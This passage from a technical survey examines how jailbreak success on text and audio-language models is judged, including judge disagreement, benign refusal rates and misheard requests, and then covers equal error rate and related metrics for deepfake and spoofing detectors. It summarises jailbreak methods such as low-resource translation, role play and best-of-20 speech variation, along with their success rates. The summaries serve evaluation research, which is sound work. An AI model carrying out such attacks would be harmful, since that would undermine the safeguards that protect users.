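OpenAI Moderation comes closest to the human rate, although it found only 13 of the 48 successes. Its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Plain percentage agreement would not reveal the problem either, because it matches the human label on 92.3% of responses, and a judge that called everything a failure would match on 95.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says "success",

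$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. OpenAI Moderation scored 0.21, while the best of the eight judges, GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer, scored 0.81.

The judges also disagreed about which model was weaker. The human labels show little difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3, and six of the eight judges put their attack success rates within one percentage point of each other. But the HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 labelled successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which is given only the response and not the request, flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the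 human labels count as failures. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

The human labels may contain errors, because they come from a single annotator who sometimes could not tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10, and disagreed on the other 112. All eight also ranked a second, much stronger attack far above GCG. Changing the judge is therefore more likely to reverse a comparison between two low success rates than one between 5% and 90%.

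Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found much larger disagreements, again on text models. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests each and scored them with keyword matching, a trained classifier and a rubric-based judge. The rubric has the judge decide whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rate how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5:

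$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A response counts as a success if it scores above 0.5. A response rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while one rated 3 on one scale and 4 on the other passes.

One of the attacks translated the requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of the 150 combinations of request and model under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the rubric. It was the best of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the worst by the third. Of 50 final responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help with the request. But the rubric wasn't always the strictest measure, since an attack based on fictional scenarios scored 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric.

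The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of responses allowed, even under one judge. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% under the rubric and the fictional-scenario attack scored 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses per request, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the fictional-scenario attack scored 66%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

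In another test, they sent Llama 2 each of the 50 unaltered requests 100 times. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of requests and the rubric for 50%. An informal check by hand found at least one for about 42%. That supports the rubric over keyword matching here, but Nguyen and colleagues did not formally validate their rubric judge, so the 2.7% is also uncertain.

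### One judge for ten audio-language models

In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) used one judge to evaluate five attacks and two defences on ten open-source audio-language models. They turned 100 harmful and 100 benign written requests into synthetic speech. The judge, the 20-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-safeguard, returned 1 if the response gave specific, usable help with the harmful request and 0 if it refused, stayed vague or answered only a harmless part. It did not have to decide whether a request was harmful, because the requests were already labelled in the dataset. Four graduate students labelled a sample drawn from every combination of attack and defence, and the judge agreed with them at a kappa of 0.858. This figure pools all ten models, so it can't show whether the judge was more lenient with some of them.

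They also measured the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Without it, a model that refused everything would look perfectly secure. These are some of their results, averaged over the ten models:

| | No defence | Input filter | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, harmful request without an attack | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Attack success rate, request recast as role play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
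| Attack success rate, best of 20 ways of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Benign refusal rate | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

With the defensive prompt, an instruction to refuse harmful requests, the models had far lower attack success rates than with the filter, but they also refused nearly half of the harmless requests (last row). The same trade-off appears between individual models. Without a defence, MOSS-Audio-4B had the lowest average attack success rate of the ten, 5.3%, but refused 56% of benign requests. DeSTA2.5-Audio averaged 9.7% and refused 18%. Many people would prefer DeSTA2.5-Audio, but a table of attack success rates alone would rank it lower.

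Feng and colleagues included the condition with no attack in these averages. Their overall figure without a defence is 24.5%, but it would be 28.0% for the five attacks alone.

Judges seem to agree more readily about refusal than about harm. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Feng and colleagues measured how often audio-language models refuse harmless requests, and compared their judge with four others on one model's responses. Each of the others agreed with theirs on 95% to 96% of the labels, and switching judges changed the refusal rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. But as they acknowledge, a refusal rate doesn't measure how good the answers are when the model doesn't refuse. Their rule also counts a reply as a refusal if the model says it is unable to help, so a model that says it couldn't make out the speech is scored the same as one that declines the request.

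Their third measure is time. A harmful request without an attack took 3.3 seconds from preparing the audio to judging the response. The role-play attack took 11.9 seconds and had a 37.6% success rate, while the best-of-20 attack took 74.8 seconds and had a 45.8% success rate. The stronger attack therefore gained 8 percentage points but took about six times as long. These times depend on the hardware and include running the judge, which a real attacker might not need to do, but the ratio still helps readers compare the effort behind the two success rates.

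### Requests that the model mishears

An audio-language model may mishear a spoken request and give an irrelevant answer, whereas a text model receives the exact words the user typed. Keyword matching counts an irrelevant answer as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, while a judge that looks for harmful help counts it as a failed attack, which makes the model look safe.

This probably affects published comparisons of speech and text. Peng and colleagues found that two older models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, had much higher attack success rates with text than with audio, and they attributed the gap to the models' relatively poor performance on audio. The models may have given fewer harmful answers to spoken prompts only because they understood them less well.

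In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) classed a harmless response to a misunderstood request as "safe by accident". They recorded volunteers reading harmful or stereotyped content in five languages and tested eight models, without any attack. Their judge, GPT-5.5, labelled separately whether each response was safe and whether it related to the request. GPT-realtime-2 was the safest model overall, but 9.9% of its responses were safe by accident. This seems to be a problem with particular models, because human annotators found that only 3.6% of a sample of 250 responses from all eight models were unrelated to the request.

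*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) labelled replies from nine audio-language models as refusals, deflections (off-topic or irrelevant replies) or jailbroken, and compared requests in one language with requests that mixed two. For Audio Flamingo 3, the jailbroken share rose from 23.6% in single-language speech to 27.8% in mixtures of two non-English languages, while deflections rose from 9.6% to 27.3%. Among the replies that either refused or complied, the jailbroken share rose from about 26% to 38%. The increase looks much smaller over all requests because deflections count as failed attacks, and mixed-language speech produced many more of them. However, some deflections may be deliberate evasion, so excluding them all could overcorrect.

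A matched set of harmless requests helps to separate the two. Averaged over the nine models, compliance with harmless requests fell from 70.9% in single-language speech to 55.7% in the non-English mixtures, and deflection rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. The models clearly understood less, which alone should have reduced compliance with harmful requests too, but the jailbroken share rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding cannot explain the jailbreaks.

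The same control casts doubt on some refusals. SALMONN, one of the nine models, refused 72.0% of harmful requests in a single language and 61.8% of harmless ones. It also scored below 4% on a transcription test, while six of the other models scored above 87%. Its refusals are therefore weak evidence that it recognised harm. Ceccatelli and colleagues also count an empty output as a refusal, following the benchmark from which they took their requests. However, a model may return nothing because it failed to process the audio.

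The judge was less reliable when speech was harder to follow. It agreed with human annotators on 87.8% of responses to single-language requests, but on only 76.7% for the non-English mixture they checked. The annotators also agreed less with each other on that mixture, and almost all their disagreements were about whether a reply was a deflection or a jailbreak. Across all conditions, the judge and the annotators confused refusals with jailbreaks in only 0.6% of comparisons. The refusal rate in this study is therefore more reliable than the jailbroken share, which depends more on who classifies the replies.

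Researchers can reduce mishearing before the test. Feng and colleagues used Whisper, a speech recogniser, to check altered recordings and regenerated those with too many transcription errors. This rules out recordings that Whisper transcribes badly, but a weaker target model may still mishear the rest.

### Judging speech or a transcript

Most of these judges work from text, not audio. Feng and colleagues gave theirs the request as text, and Peng and colleagues scored only text responses. Savoldi and colleagues transcribed the spoken requests with Whisper because judges that take audio input currently perform worse. A transcript is a reasonable choice when the harm lies in the words, such as instructions for a crime. But it leaves out tone of voice, which could matter for a threat or for mockery. If the target model answers aloud, a transcription error can also change the reply the judge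 reads.

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares judges that receive spoken dialogues as text, as audio or as both. The input format changed the judges' sensitivity (the share of unsafe dialogues they catch, which is the TPR in the formula above) and specificity (the share of safe dialogues they pass, which is one minus the FPR). The effect varied by judge, with Gemini's judgments changing little and Qwen's specificity rising when it received the transcript along with the audio. The same judge model can therefore produce two different attack success rates for one set of spoken replies, depending on whether it receives them as audio or as text.

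## Equal error rate and the threshold behind it

Researchers can count the errors of verifiers and deepfake detectors without a judge, because the test set's labels show which recordings are genuine. The count depends on the threshold, and the equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022), a survey, found that more than three-quarters of the papers it covered reported equal error rate. Finding that threshold requires labels showing which recordings are fake, and a deployed system doesn't have them.

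### Computing the rate from a list of scores

Suppose a detector gives five genuine recordings scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and four fakes scores of 0.65, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. It accepts anything above the threshold. As the threshold rises, the error counts change only when it passes one of the nine scores, so a researcher has just a few cases to check. These are the ones near the crossing:

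| Threshold between | Genuine rejected | Fakes accepted | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| 0.6 and 0.65 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| 0.65 and 0.7 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 40% | 0% | 40 |

The two rates never meet exactly, because one moves in fifths and the other in quarters. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression*, give the usual approximation, which takes the threshold with the smallest gap and averages the two rates there:

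$$\hat\tau = \arg\min_{\tau}\,\big|\text{FRR}(\tau) - \text{FAR}(\tau)\big|, \qquad \text{EER} \approx \frac{\text{FRR}(\hat\tau) + \text{FAR}(\hat\tau)}{2}$$

Here that gives 22.5%. Software that joins the points with straight lines and reads off the crossing would give 25%, because the false acceptance rate stays at 25% while the false rejection rate rises from 20% to 40%. With thousands of recordings, the two methods almost agree.

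Every row of the table depends on the labels. Without them, the researcher could still sort the nine scores but wouldn't know that the 0.65 belongs to a fake. The equal error rate therefore has a threshold, which is determined using the test labels. Some papers, including the survey *Audio Deepfake Detection* (2023), call the measure "threshold-free", which is true only in the sense that the researcher doesn't have to pick the threshold.

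### One attack, five numbers

The effect is easiest to see with a verifier whose scores follow known distributions. Let genuine users' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, written $N(2,1)$, and impostors' scores follow $N(0,1)$. The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 1, halfway between the means. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal cumulative distribution function,

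$$\text{FAR}(1) = 1 - \Phi(1) = 15.9\%, \qquad \text{FRR}(1) = \Phi(1 - 2) = 15.9\%$$

Now an attack adds 1 to every impostor score, so that impostors follow $N(1,1)$. Researchers could report the result in at least five ways.

- With the threshold still at 1, half of the impostors get in, so the false acceptance rate is 50%.
- The verifier originally rejected 84.1% of impostors. The attack gets in those who scored between 0 and 1, who make up 34.1% of all impostors, so the attack success rate among rejected impostors is 34.1/84.1, or 40.6%.
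- A researcher who recomputes the equal error rate on the attacked data gets a new threshold of 1.5 and a rate of $1 - \Phi(0.5)$, or 30.9%.
- The area under the curve is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$ when the two means are $d$ apart and both standard deviations are 1. It falls from 0.92 to 0.76.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of genuine users accepted and the share of impostors rejected. At the old threshold it falls from 84.1% to 67.1%.

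| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate at threshold 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| Attack success rate among rejected impostors | – | 40.6% |
| Equal error rate, recomputed | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Area under the curve | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy at threshold 1 | 84.1% | 67.1% |

Balanced accuracy is one minus the half total error rate (HTER), the mean of the two error rates at a stated threshold:

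$$\text{HTER}(\tau) = \frac{\text{FAR}(\tau) + \text{FRR}(\tau)}{2}$$

The half total error rate in the example goes from 15.9% to 32.9%.

All of these numbers are correct and describe the same attack, but a reader who found 30.9% in one paper and 50% in another would probably think the second attack was stronger. The 30.9% applies to a verifier whose operator noticed the attack, collected labelled examples and raised the threshold to 1.5. That operator would also turn away 30.9% of rightful users, up from 15.9%. If nobody has reacted to the attack yet, 50% is the relevant figure.

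The 50% false acceptance rate is also a limited measure, because it depends on the threshold. If the operator had set the threshold at 2.33, which accepted 1% of impostors before the attack, the same attack would have raised false acceptance to 9.2%. The recomputed equal error rate would be 30.9% in both cases.

A change in recording conditions can also change the verifier's decisions without changing the equal error rate. Suppose a new microphone adds 1 to every score, for genuine users and impostors alike. The distributions are as far apart as before, so the equal error rate is still 15.9%. But at the old threshold, the verifier now accepts 50% of impostors and rejects only 2.3% of genuine users. If the microphone instead subtracted 2 from every score, the verifier would reject 84.1% of genuine users, and the equal error rate would still be 15.9%.

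### Accuracy at a fitted threshold

Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) argue that the equal error rate is over-optimistic because it uses a new threshold for each test set, while a deployed detector needs one threshold for all incoming audio. Their toolkit, *AUDDT*, runs a deepfake detector on 31 datasets and reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, 0.5 by default. On EnvSDD, a set of environmental sounds, a detector trained only on ASVspoof 2019 had an equal error rate of 42.7%. At the fixed threshold, it caught 25.6% of the fakes and passed 82.0% of the real sounds.

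Their paper mistakenly defines the equal error rate as the mean of the true positive rate and the false positive rate. At the threshold where both error rates equal $e$, the true positive rate is $1 - e$, so anyone who copied this definition into code would get 50%, however good the detector is. The correct calculation averages the false positive and false negative rates.

Zhu and colleagues also warn that some papers take the threshold from the equal error rate on the test set and then report accuracy at that threshold. This accuracy adds no information, because a detector that is wrong on a share $e$ of the genuine recordings and the same share $e$ of the fakes is wrong on a share $e$ of any mixture of them, so its accuracy is $1 - e$. For example, if the equal error rate is 7.6%, the accuracy at that threshold is 92.4%.

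A reader can convert accuracy into an equal error rate only if the accuracy was measured at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. At that threshold, 99% accuracy corresponds to an equal error rate of 1%. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, illustrate how badly detectors generalise by citing 99% accuracy on ASVspoof and an equal error rate above 50% on other data. The second result is terrible, but the size of the drop is unclear because the accuracy may have been measured at another threshold.

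### Keeping the old threshold on new recordings

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, measured how far the equal error rate can be from a detector's performance in deployment. They took SSL-AASIST, a widely used deepfake detector trained on the synthetic and converted speech in ASVspoof 2019, and left the model unchanged. They set its threshold at the equal-error point on ASVspoof 2019 test recordings, a score of 4.97. Then they applied that threshold to In-the-Wild, which contains speech recorded outside the studio, and to part of the deepfake set from ASVspoof 2021.

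| Test set | Equal error rate | Bona fide speech rejected at 4.97 | Fakes accepted at 4.97 | Half total error rate at 4.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.21% | about 0.2% | about 0.2% | about 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 17.1% |

At the transferred threshold of 4.97, the detector rejected about 15,700 of the 19,963 bona fide recordings in In-the-Wild and accepted only about 35 of the 11,816 fakes. From its equal error rate of 11.2%, a reader could conclude that the detector had become worse but might still be useful. The rate was that low because most bona fide recordings still scored higher than most fakes, even though most of them scored below the threshold.

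The half total error rate shows that a detector fails, but not whether it mostly accepts fakes or rejects genuine speech. A detector that accepted 78.7% of fakes and rejected 0.3% of genuine speech would also score 39.5%. At a bank, this detector would let in most attackers, while the one that scored 39.5% by rejecting genuine speech would lock out most customers. Zhou and Wang therefore recommend that papers report the half total error rate at a transferred threshold, or the two error rates behind it, alongside the equal error rate.

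Their numbers come from a single detector. They used In-the-Wild in full, but only four of nine parts of the ASVspoof 2019 test data and four of 80 parts of the 2021 set, so results on the complete sets could differ. The equal-error threshold also wasn't unique. With 3,300 bona fide recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 subset, the false rejection rate moves in steps of 0.03 percentage points, and any threshold from 4.97 to 5.44 was about equally good there. Choosing 5.44 would have raised the half total error rate on In-the-Wild only from 39.5% to 40.2%. The decision to use the equal-error point at all mattered more. An operator more worried about rejecting real customers could have set a lower threshold, and would have seen less damage on In-the-Wild.

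### Why rescaling the scores changes nothing

An obvious remedy is to adjust the scores to the new recordings. Zhou and Wang prove that a large family of such adjustments can't change the equal error rate. Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function, meaning that a higher score always stays higher after the adjustment. Then for every threshold $\tau$,

$$\{x : g(s(x)) > g(\tau)\} = \{x : s(x) > \tau\}$$

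The system accepts the same recordings at threshold $g(\tau)$ after the adjustment as it did at $\tau$ before. Conversely, any threshold on the adjusted scores gives the same accepted recordings as some threshold on the original scores, because the adjustment keeps the recordings in the same order. The adjustment therefore leaves the available pairs of false acceptance and false rejection rates unchanged, including the pair where the rates are equal.

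In the normal-distribution example, replacing each score $s$ by $2s + 5$ moves the equal-error threshold from 1 to 7 and leaves the rate at 15.9%. An operator who kept the threshold at 1 would accept everyone whose original score was above −2, including 97.7% of impostors. The proof also implies that if a paper reports a lower equal error rate from an increasing transform, the gain must come from a bug or from test labels that leaked into the method.

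Zhou and Wang tested seven adjustments that use no labels from the new recordings. For each one, they applied the same adjustment to the ASVspoof 2019 scores and reset the threshold using the adjusted scores. In the table, an asterisk marks adjustments the proof covers, and a dash marks results they don't report.

| Adjustment | In-the-Wild: equal error rate | In-the-Wild: half total error rate | ASVspoof 2021: half total error rate |
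|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18% | 39.49% | 17.05% |
| Standardise the scores* | 11.18% | 45.02% | – |
| Rescale and shift, using guessed labels* | 11.18% | 24.39% | 50.00% |
| Align the average features* | 11.18% | 46.65% | – |
| Match the spread of the features (CORAL) | 11.09% | 43.69% | 15.46% |
| Normalise by similar new recordings | 60.16% | 60.70% | – |
| Normalise by similar bona fide recordings from ASVspoof 2019 | 12.11% | 38.63% | 18.08% |
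| Refit the normalisation layers | 11.23% | 39.26% | – |

The starred rows match the unadjusted equal error rate exactly, as they must, but their half total error rates range from 24.4% to 46.7%. A paper that reported only equal error rates would have shown the best and worst of these methods as identical.

With the method that did best on In-the-Wild, the detector accepted every recording in ASVspoof 2021, which gives a half total error rate of 50%. The method treats the top quarter of scores as bona fide and the bottom quarter as fake, then fits a rescaling to those guesses. But 96% of the ASVspoof 2021 recordings were fake, so the top quarter was mostly fake too. Running the fit to convergence lowered the error to 17.4%, which was still no better than leaving the scores unadjusted.

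Normalising by similar new recordings did change the ranking, but made it worse. The method comes from speaker verification, where researchers compare a score with the scores of known impostors. Here the recordings most similar to a fake were often other fakes, so the comparison removed much of the difference between fakes and genuine speech. The equal error rate was 60.2%, and a rate above 50% means that fakes tend to score higher than genuine recordings.

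### The case for the equal error rate

Furuhashi, Yamagishi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection*, use the equal error rate while acknowledging that it needs test labels. They want to measure how well a detector separates the two classes, apart from its calibration, which is how well its scores suit the threshold it uses. They studied face images, but the argument applies equally to audio. When they added new training images to a detector in batches, its equal error rate fell from 22.5% to 2.5%. If they had measured errors at a fixed threshold, part of any change might have come from retraining that shifted the scores up or down.

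The distinction also matters in practice because resetting a threshold is much easier than building a better detector. On In-the-Wild, an operator with enough labelled recordings could have cut SSL-AASIST's half total error rate from 39.5% to about 11% by lowering the threshold. Reducing it much further would require a detector that ranks recordings better. The 11.2% figure is arguably more relevant to a researcher comparing model designs.

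Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, give the equal error rate a stronger justification. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of attempts are genuine, and that the verifier outputs a correct likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the score is for a genuine user than for an impostor. The operator makes the fewest errors by accepting when this ratio exceeds $(1-\pi)/\pi$. The overall error rate is then

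$$P_e(\pi) = \pi \,\text{FRR} + (1 - \pi)\,\text{FAR}$$

with both rates taken at that threshold. Changing $\pi$ slightly changes the weights on the two rates and also moves the threshold. But the threshold was already the best one, so a tiny move adds as many errors of one kind as it removes of the other. Only the change in weights is left:

$$\frac{dP_e}{d\pi} = \text{FRR} - \text{FAR}$$

This is zero where the two rates are equal. Brümmer and colleagues show that the curve is concave, so that point is its maximum, and the error rate there is the equal error rate itself. An operator could also ignore the speech and always accept, or always reject, and would be wrong on a share $1-\pi$ or $\pi$ of attempts. Together these facts give

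$$P_e(\pi) \le \min(\pi,\; 1 - \pi,\; \text{EER})$$

So if the scores are well calibrated and the threshold is the best one for the mix of genuine users and impostors, the overall error rate is never higher than the equal error rate, whatever the mix. If 90% of attempts in the earlier example are genuine, the best threshold is about −0.1 and the overall error rate is 7.0%, below both the 10% that comes from accepting everyone and the equal error rate of 15.9%. But at that threshold the verifier lets in 54% of impostors, because impostors are rare and both kinds of error count equally. Few banks would want to count them equally, and cost-based measures let them weight the errors differently. *SVEva Fair* (2021) notes that the speaker recognition evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency, don't promote the equal error rate because it lacks such weights.

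The guarantee also fails when the scores are no longer calibrated for the threshold, as happens under attack. In the example, with equal numbers of genuine users and attacked impostors, the overall error rate at the old threshold is 32.9%, above the recomputed equal error rate of 30.9%. Ordinary changes in data can also upset calibration. Brümmer and colleagues tested one verifier on three datasets. Its calibration was by far the worst on very clean speech, where its equal error rate was only about 0.1% but its actual errors far exceeded the bound. A second verifier, with a more complex scoring stage and more varied training data, was much better calibrated on all three. Developers can therefore improve calibration, but they have to measure it separately from the equal error rate.

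Even as a measure of separation, the equal error rate reflects performance at only one threshold. Take a second verifier with the same impostor scores, $N(0,1)$, but genuine scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Its equal error rate is also 15.9%, again at a threshold of 1. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, however, the original verifier rejects 63% of genuine users and the new one rejects 37%, so a bank that wanted a strict threshold should prefer the new one despite the identical equal error rates.

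### Names that switch between papers

Reporting the two error rates separately avoids many of these problems, but only if readers know which rate is which. Papers on deepfake detection use the same words for opposite errors:

| Work | Term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Audio Deepfake Detection* | false alarm | a fake passed as real |
| Xiao and colleagues | false acceptance | a fake passed as real |
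| *Bona fide Cross Testing* | false positive | real speech was flagged as fake |
| Zhang and colleagues | false positive | real speech was flagged as fake |
| Luong and colleagues | false alarm | real speech was flagged as fake |

The third row refers to *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025). The last two rows refer to *Range-Based Equal Error Rate for Spoof Localization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *Robust Localization of Partially Fake Speech* (Luong, Rimon and colleagues, 2025).

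The confusion arises because a detector can be used either to find fakes or to screen speech before it reaches a speaker verifier. When the goal is to find fakes, a fake is the positive class and an alarm means "fake". A detector that screens speech for a verifier accepts what it judges genuine, and the dangerous error is a false acceptance. Zhang and colleagues treat fakes as positive, following an international standard for biometrics. In a footnote, they match their terms to those of two earlier works. By their reading, "FA" means real speech flagged as fake in one and fakes passed as real in the other.

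Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the equal error rate, because the two are equal at that threshold. At any other threshold, the consequences can be serious. Luong and colleagues write that a false alarm is far less serious than a missed detection, which is sensible if a false alarm means flagging real speech. Under the definition in *Audio Deepfake Detection*, the same sentence would mean that letting a fake through is the less serious mistake. A reader who swapped the two rates for SSL-AASIST on In-the-Wild would conclude that it let through 78.7% of fakes, when it let through 0.3%.

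Precision is the share of items the model labels positive that are positive, so it also depends on which class is treated as positive. Luong and colleagues show this with CFPRF, a model that marks which 20-millisecond segments of a recording are fake. Its published precision was 95.2%, with genuine speech as the positive class. When they made fake segments the positive class, precision was 88.8%. The equal error rate barely moved, from 7.4% to 7.6%, which they attribute to how the segments were labelled. Precision was higher for genuine speech because most segments were genuine; the published figures imply about three-fifths. A reader who wants to know how often the model is right when it calls a segment fake needs the 88.8% figure.

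### Partly fake speech

An attacker can replace only a few words in a genuine recording. A detector then has to find the fake parts, so researchers compute the equal error rate over short segments instead of whole recordings.

Luong and colleagues tested CFPRF on PartialSpoof, the dataset it was trained for, and on two others. Most of its scores lie between 0 and 1, and higher scores mean "more likely fake". The thresholds that produced its equal error rates differed greatly across the three datasets.

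| Test set | Equal error rate | Threshold that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | 7.6% | 0.09 |
| LlamaPartialSpoof | 43.3% | 0.88 |
| Half-Truth | 27.6% | 0.97 |

No single threshold could have produced all three rates. With the threshold at 0.5 on Half-Truth, the model flagged 99.3% of the fake segments, but only 24.6% of the segments it flagged were fake. It classified 43.6% of segments correctly, compared with 72.3% at the fitted threshold.

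A fixed threshold doesn't always give lower accuracy. On PartialSpoof, the model classified 93.0% of segments correctly at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 92.4% at the equal-error threshold. This result shows that accuracy at the equal-error threshold isn't a strict upper bound on real accuracy, although Zhu and colleagues call it an upper bound. The equal-error threshold balances the two error rates, but another threshold can produce fewer total errors when one class is larger or its scores are more spread out.

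Luong and colleagues also retrained CFPRF. Their version was worse on PartialSpoof, with an equal error rate of 9.8%, but better on the other two sets, at 41.7% and 15.0%. They suggest that the original had been fitted too closely to PartialSpoof. The two versions' equal error rates on PartialSpoof differ by only 2.2 percentage points, but when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of fake segments there, 81.4% of the segments flagged by the original are fake, compared with 64.3% for the retrained version.

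Segment length is another hidden choice. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on 20-millisecond segments and computed its equal error rate on PartialSpoof at several resolutions. They repeated the model's scores for shorter segments and kept the most suspicious score in each group for longer ones.

| Segment length used for scoring | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 ms | 29.8% |
| 20 ms | 12.8% |
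| 40 ms | 11.9% |
| 160 ms | 8.4% |
| 640 ms | 4.1% |
| No segments: total misclassified time | 30.4% |

The model's output was the same in every row. Longer segments make the task easier here because the model only has to detect that something within 640 milliseconds is fake. The last row is what Zhang and colleagues call the range-based equal error rate, which uses durations instead of counts of segments, so the false acceptance rate becomes the share of all fake time that the model classified as real. They recommend using this version or scoring segments shorter than those used in training.

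The jump between 20 and 10 milliseconds is suspiciously large. Halving the segment length should change the correct labels only in segments that contain a boundary between real and fake speech, and most don't. When Xiao and colleagues re-implemented the same model, they got 15.6% with 20-millisecond segments and 16.1% with the range-based measure. So the range-based measure is not inherently much harsher, and some of the original gap may come from how the labels and scores were aligned in time.

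Coarser segments don't always help the detector. On Half-Truth, the original CFPRF's equal error rate rose from 27.6% with 20-millisecond segments to 33.3% with 640-millisecond ones.

The guarantee that Brümmer and colleagues proved is also weaker for partly fake speech. Xiao and colleagues point out that, for ordinary segments, it requires treating each segment's score as independent, although neighbouring segments come from the same voice and often the same word. They could derive the guarantee for the range-based version only by assuming that scores follow the same distribution at every moment of a recording, and that averages over a long time match averages over many recordings. They leave open whether real detectors meet those conditions.

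## Accuracy, F1, area under the curve and cost-based measures

A detector's equal error rate doesn't depend on how many bona fide and fake recordings a test set contains, because each of the two error rates covers only one class. Accuracy and F1 combine results from both classes, so they change with the proportion of fake recordings as well as with the threshold.

### How the class mix changes accuracy and F1

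Let $\pi$ be the share of bona fide recordings in a test set. A detector's accuracy is then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \pi\,(1 - \text{FRR}) + (1 - \pi)(1 - \text{FAR})$$

In the part of ASVspoof 2021 that Zhou and Wang used, 96% of the recordings were fake, so a detector that always answered "fake" would be 96% accurate. It would accept no fakes but reject all bona fide speech, giving it a half total error rate of 50%, the same as random guessing. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *t-EER* that the class proportions act as hidden weights on the two kinds of error, which makes overall error rates from databases with different proportions impossible to compare.

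F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the positive class that the detector finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The F1 formula doesn't include correct decisions about the negative class ($TN$), so F1 also depends on which class the researchers call positive. Some researchers compute F1 with each class as positive, average the two scores, and call the result macro F1.

The table shows results for one detector that rejects 20% of bona fide speech and accepts 5% of fakes on every test set, so its half total error rate is 12.5% in each row.

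| Share of fakes | Accuracy of always answering "fake" | Accuracy of the detector | F1, bona fide positive | F1, fakes positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 53.3% | 97.0% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 92.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| 37% | 37.0% | 85.6% | 87.5% | 83.0% |

On the set with 96% fakes, the detector is less accurate than one that ignores the audio and labels every recording fake. Its F1 is 53% if real recordings count as the positive class and 97% if fakes do. These mixes are realistic. About 80% of the detection test recordings in ASVspoof 5, the fifth edition of the challenge, are fake, compared with 37% in the In-the-Wild dataset.

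### Five detectors and four thresholds

Schäfer and Steinebach (2026), in *Reality Check*, tested five deepfake detectors trained on ASVspoof 5. They computed F1 at four thresholds: the equal-error threshold of the test set itself, the equal-error threshold of the ASVspoof 5 test data, the point where the detector gives a 50% probability of bona fide speech, and the threshold with the highest F1 on ASVspoof 5. Only the last three could be set before seeing the new recordings. These are the results on In-the-Wild:

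| Detector | Equal error rate | F1, own equal-error threshold | F1, ASVspoof 5 equal-error threshold | F1, 50% probability | F1, best threshold on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 62.11% | 43.37% | 42.73% | 39.64% | 42.91% |
| AASIST | 26.08% | 78.07% | 48.59% | 66.99% | 44.04% |
| Whisper-based | 22.85% | 80.92% | 68.89% | 45.87% | 68.69% |
| Nes2Net | 13.69% | 88.79% | 84.77% | 64.75% | 85.85% |
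| SSL-AASIST | 10.63% | 91.35% | 77.56% | 64.65% | 88.05% |

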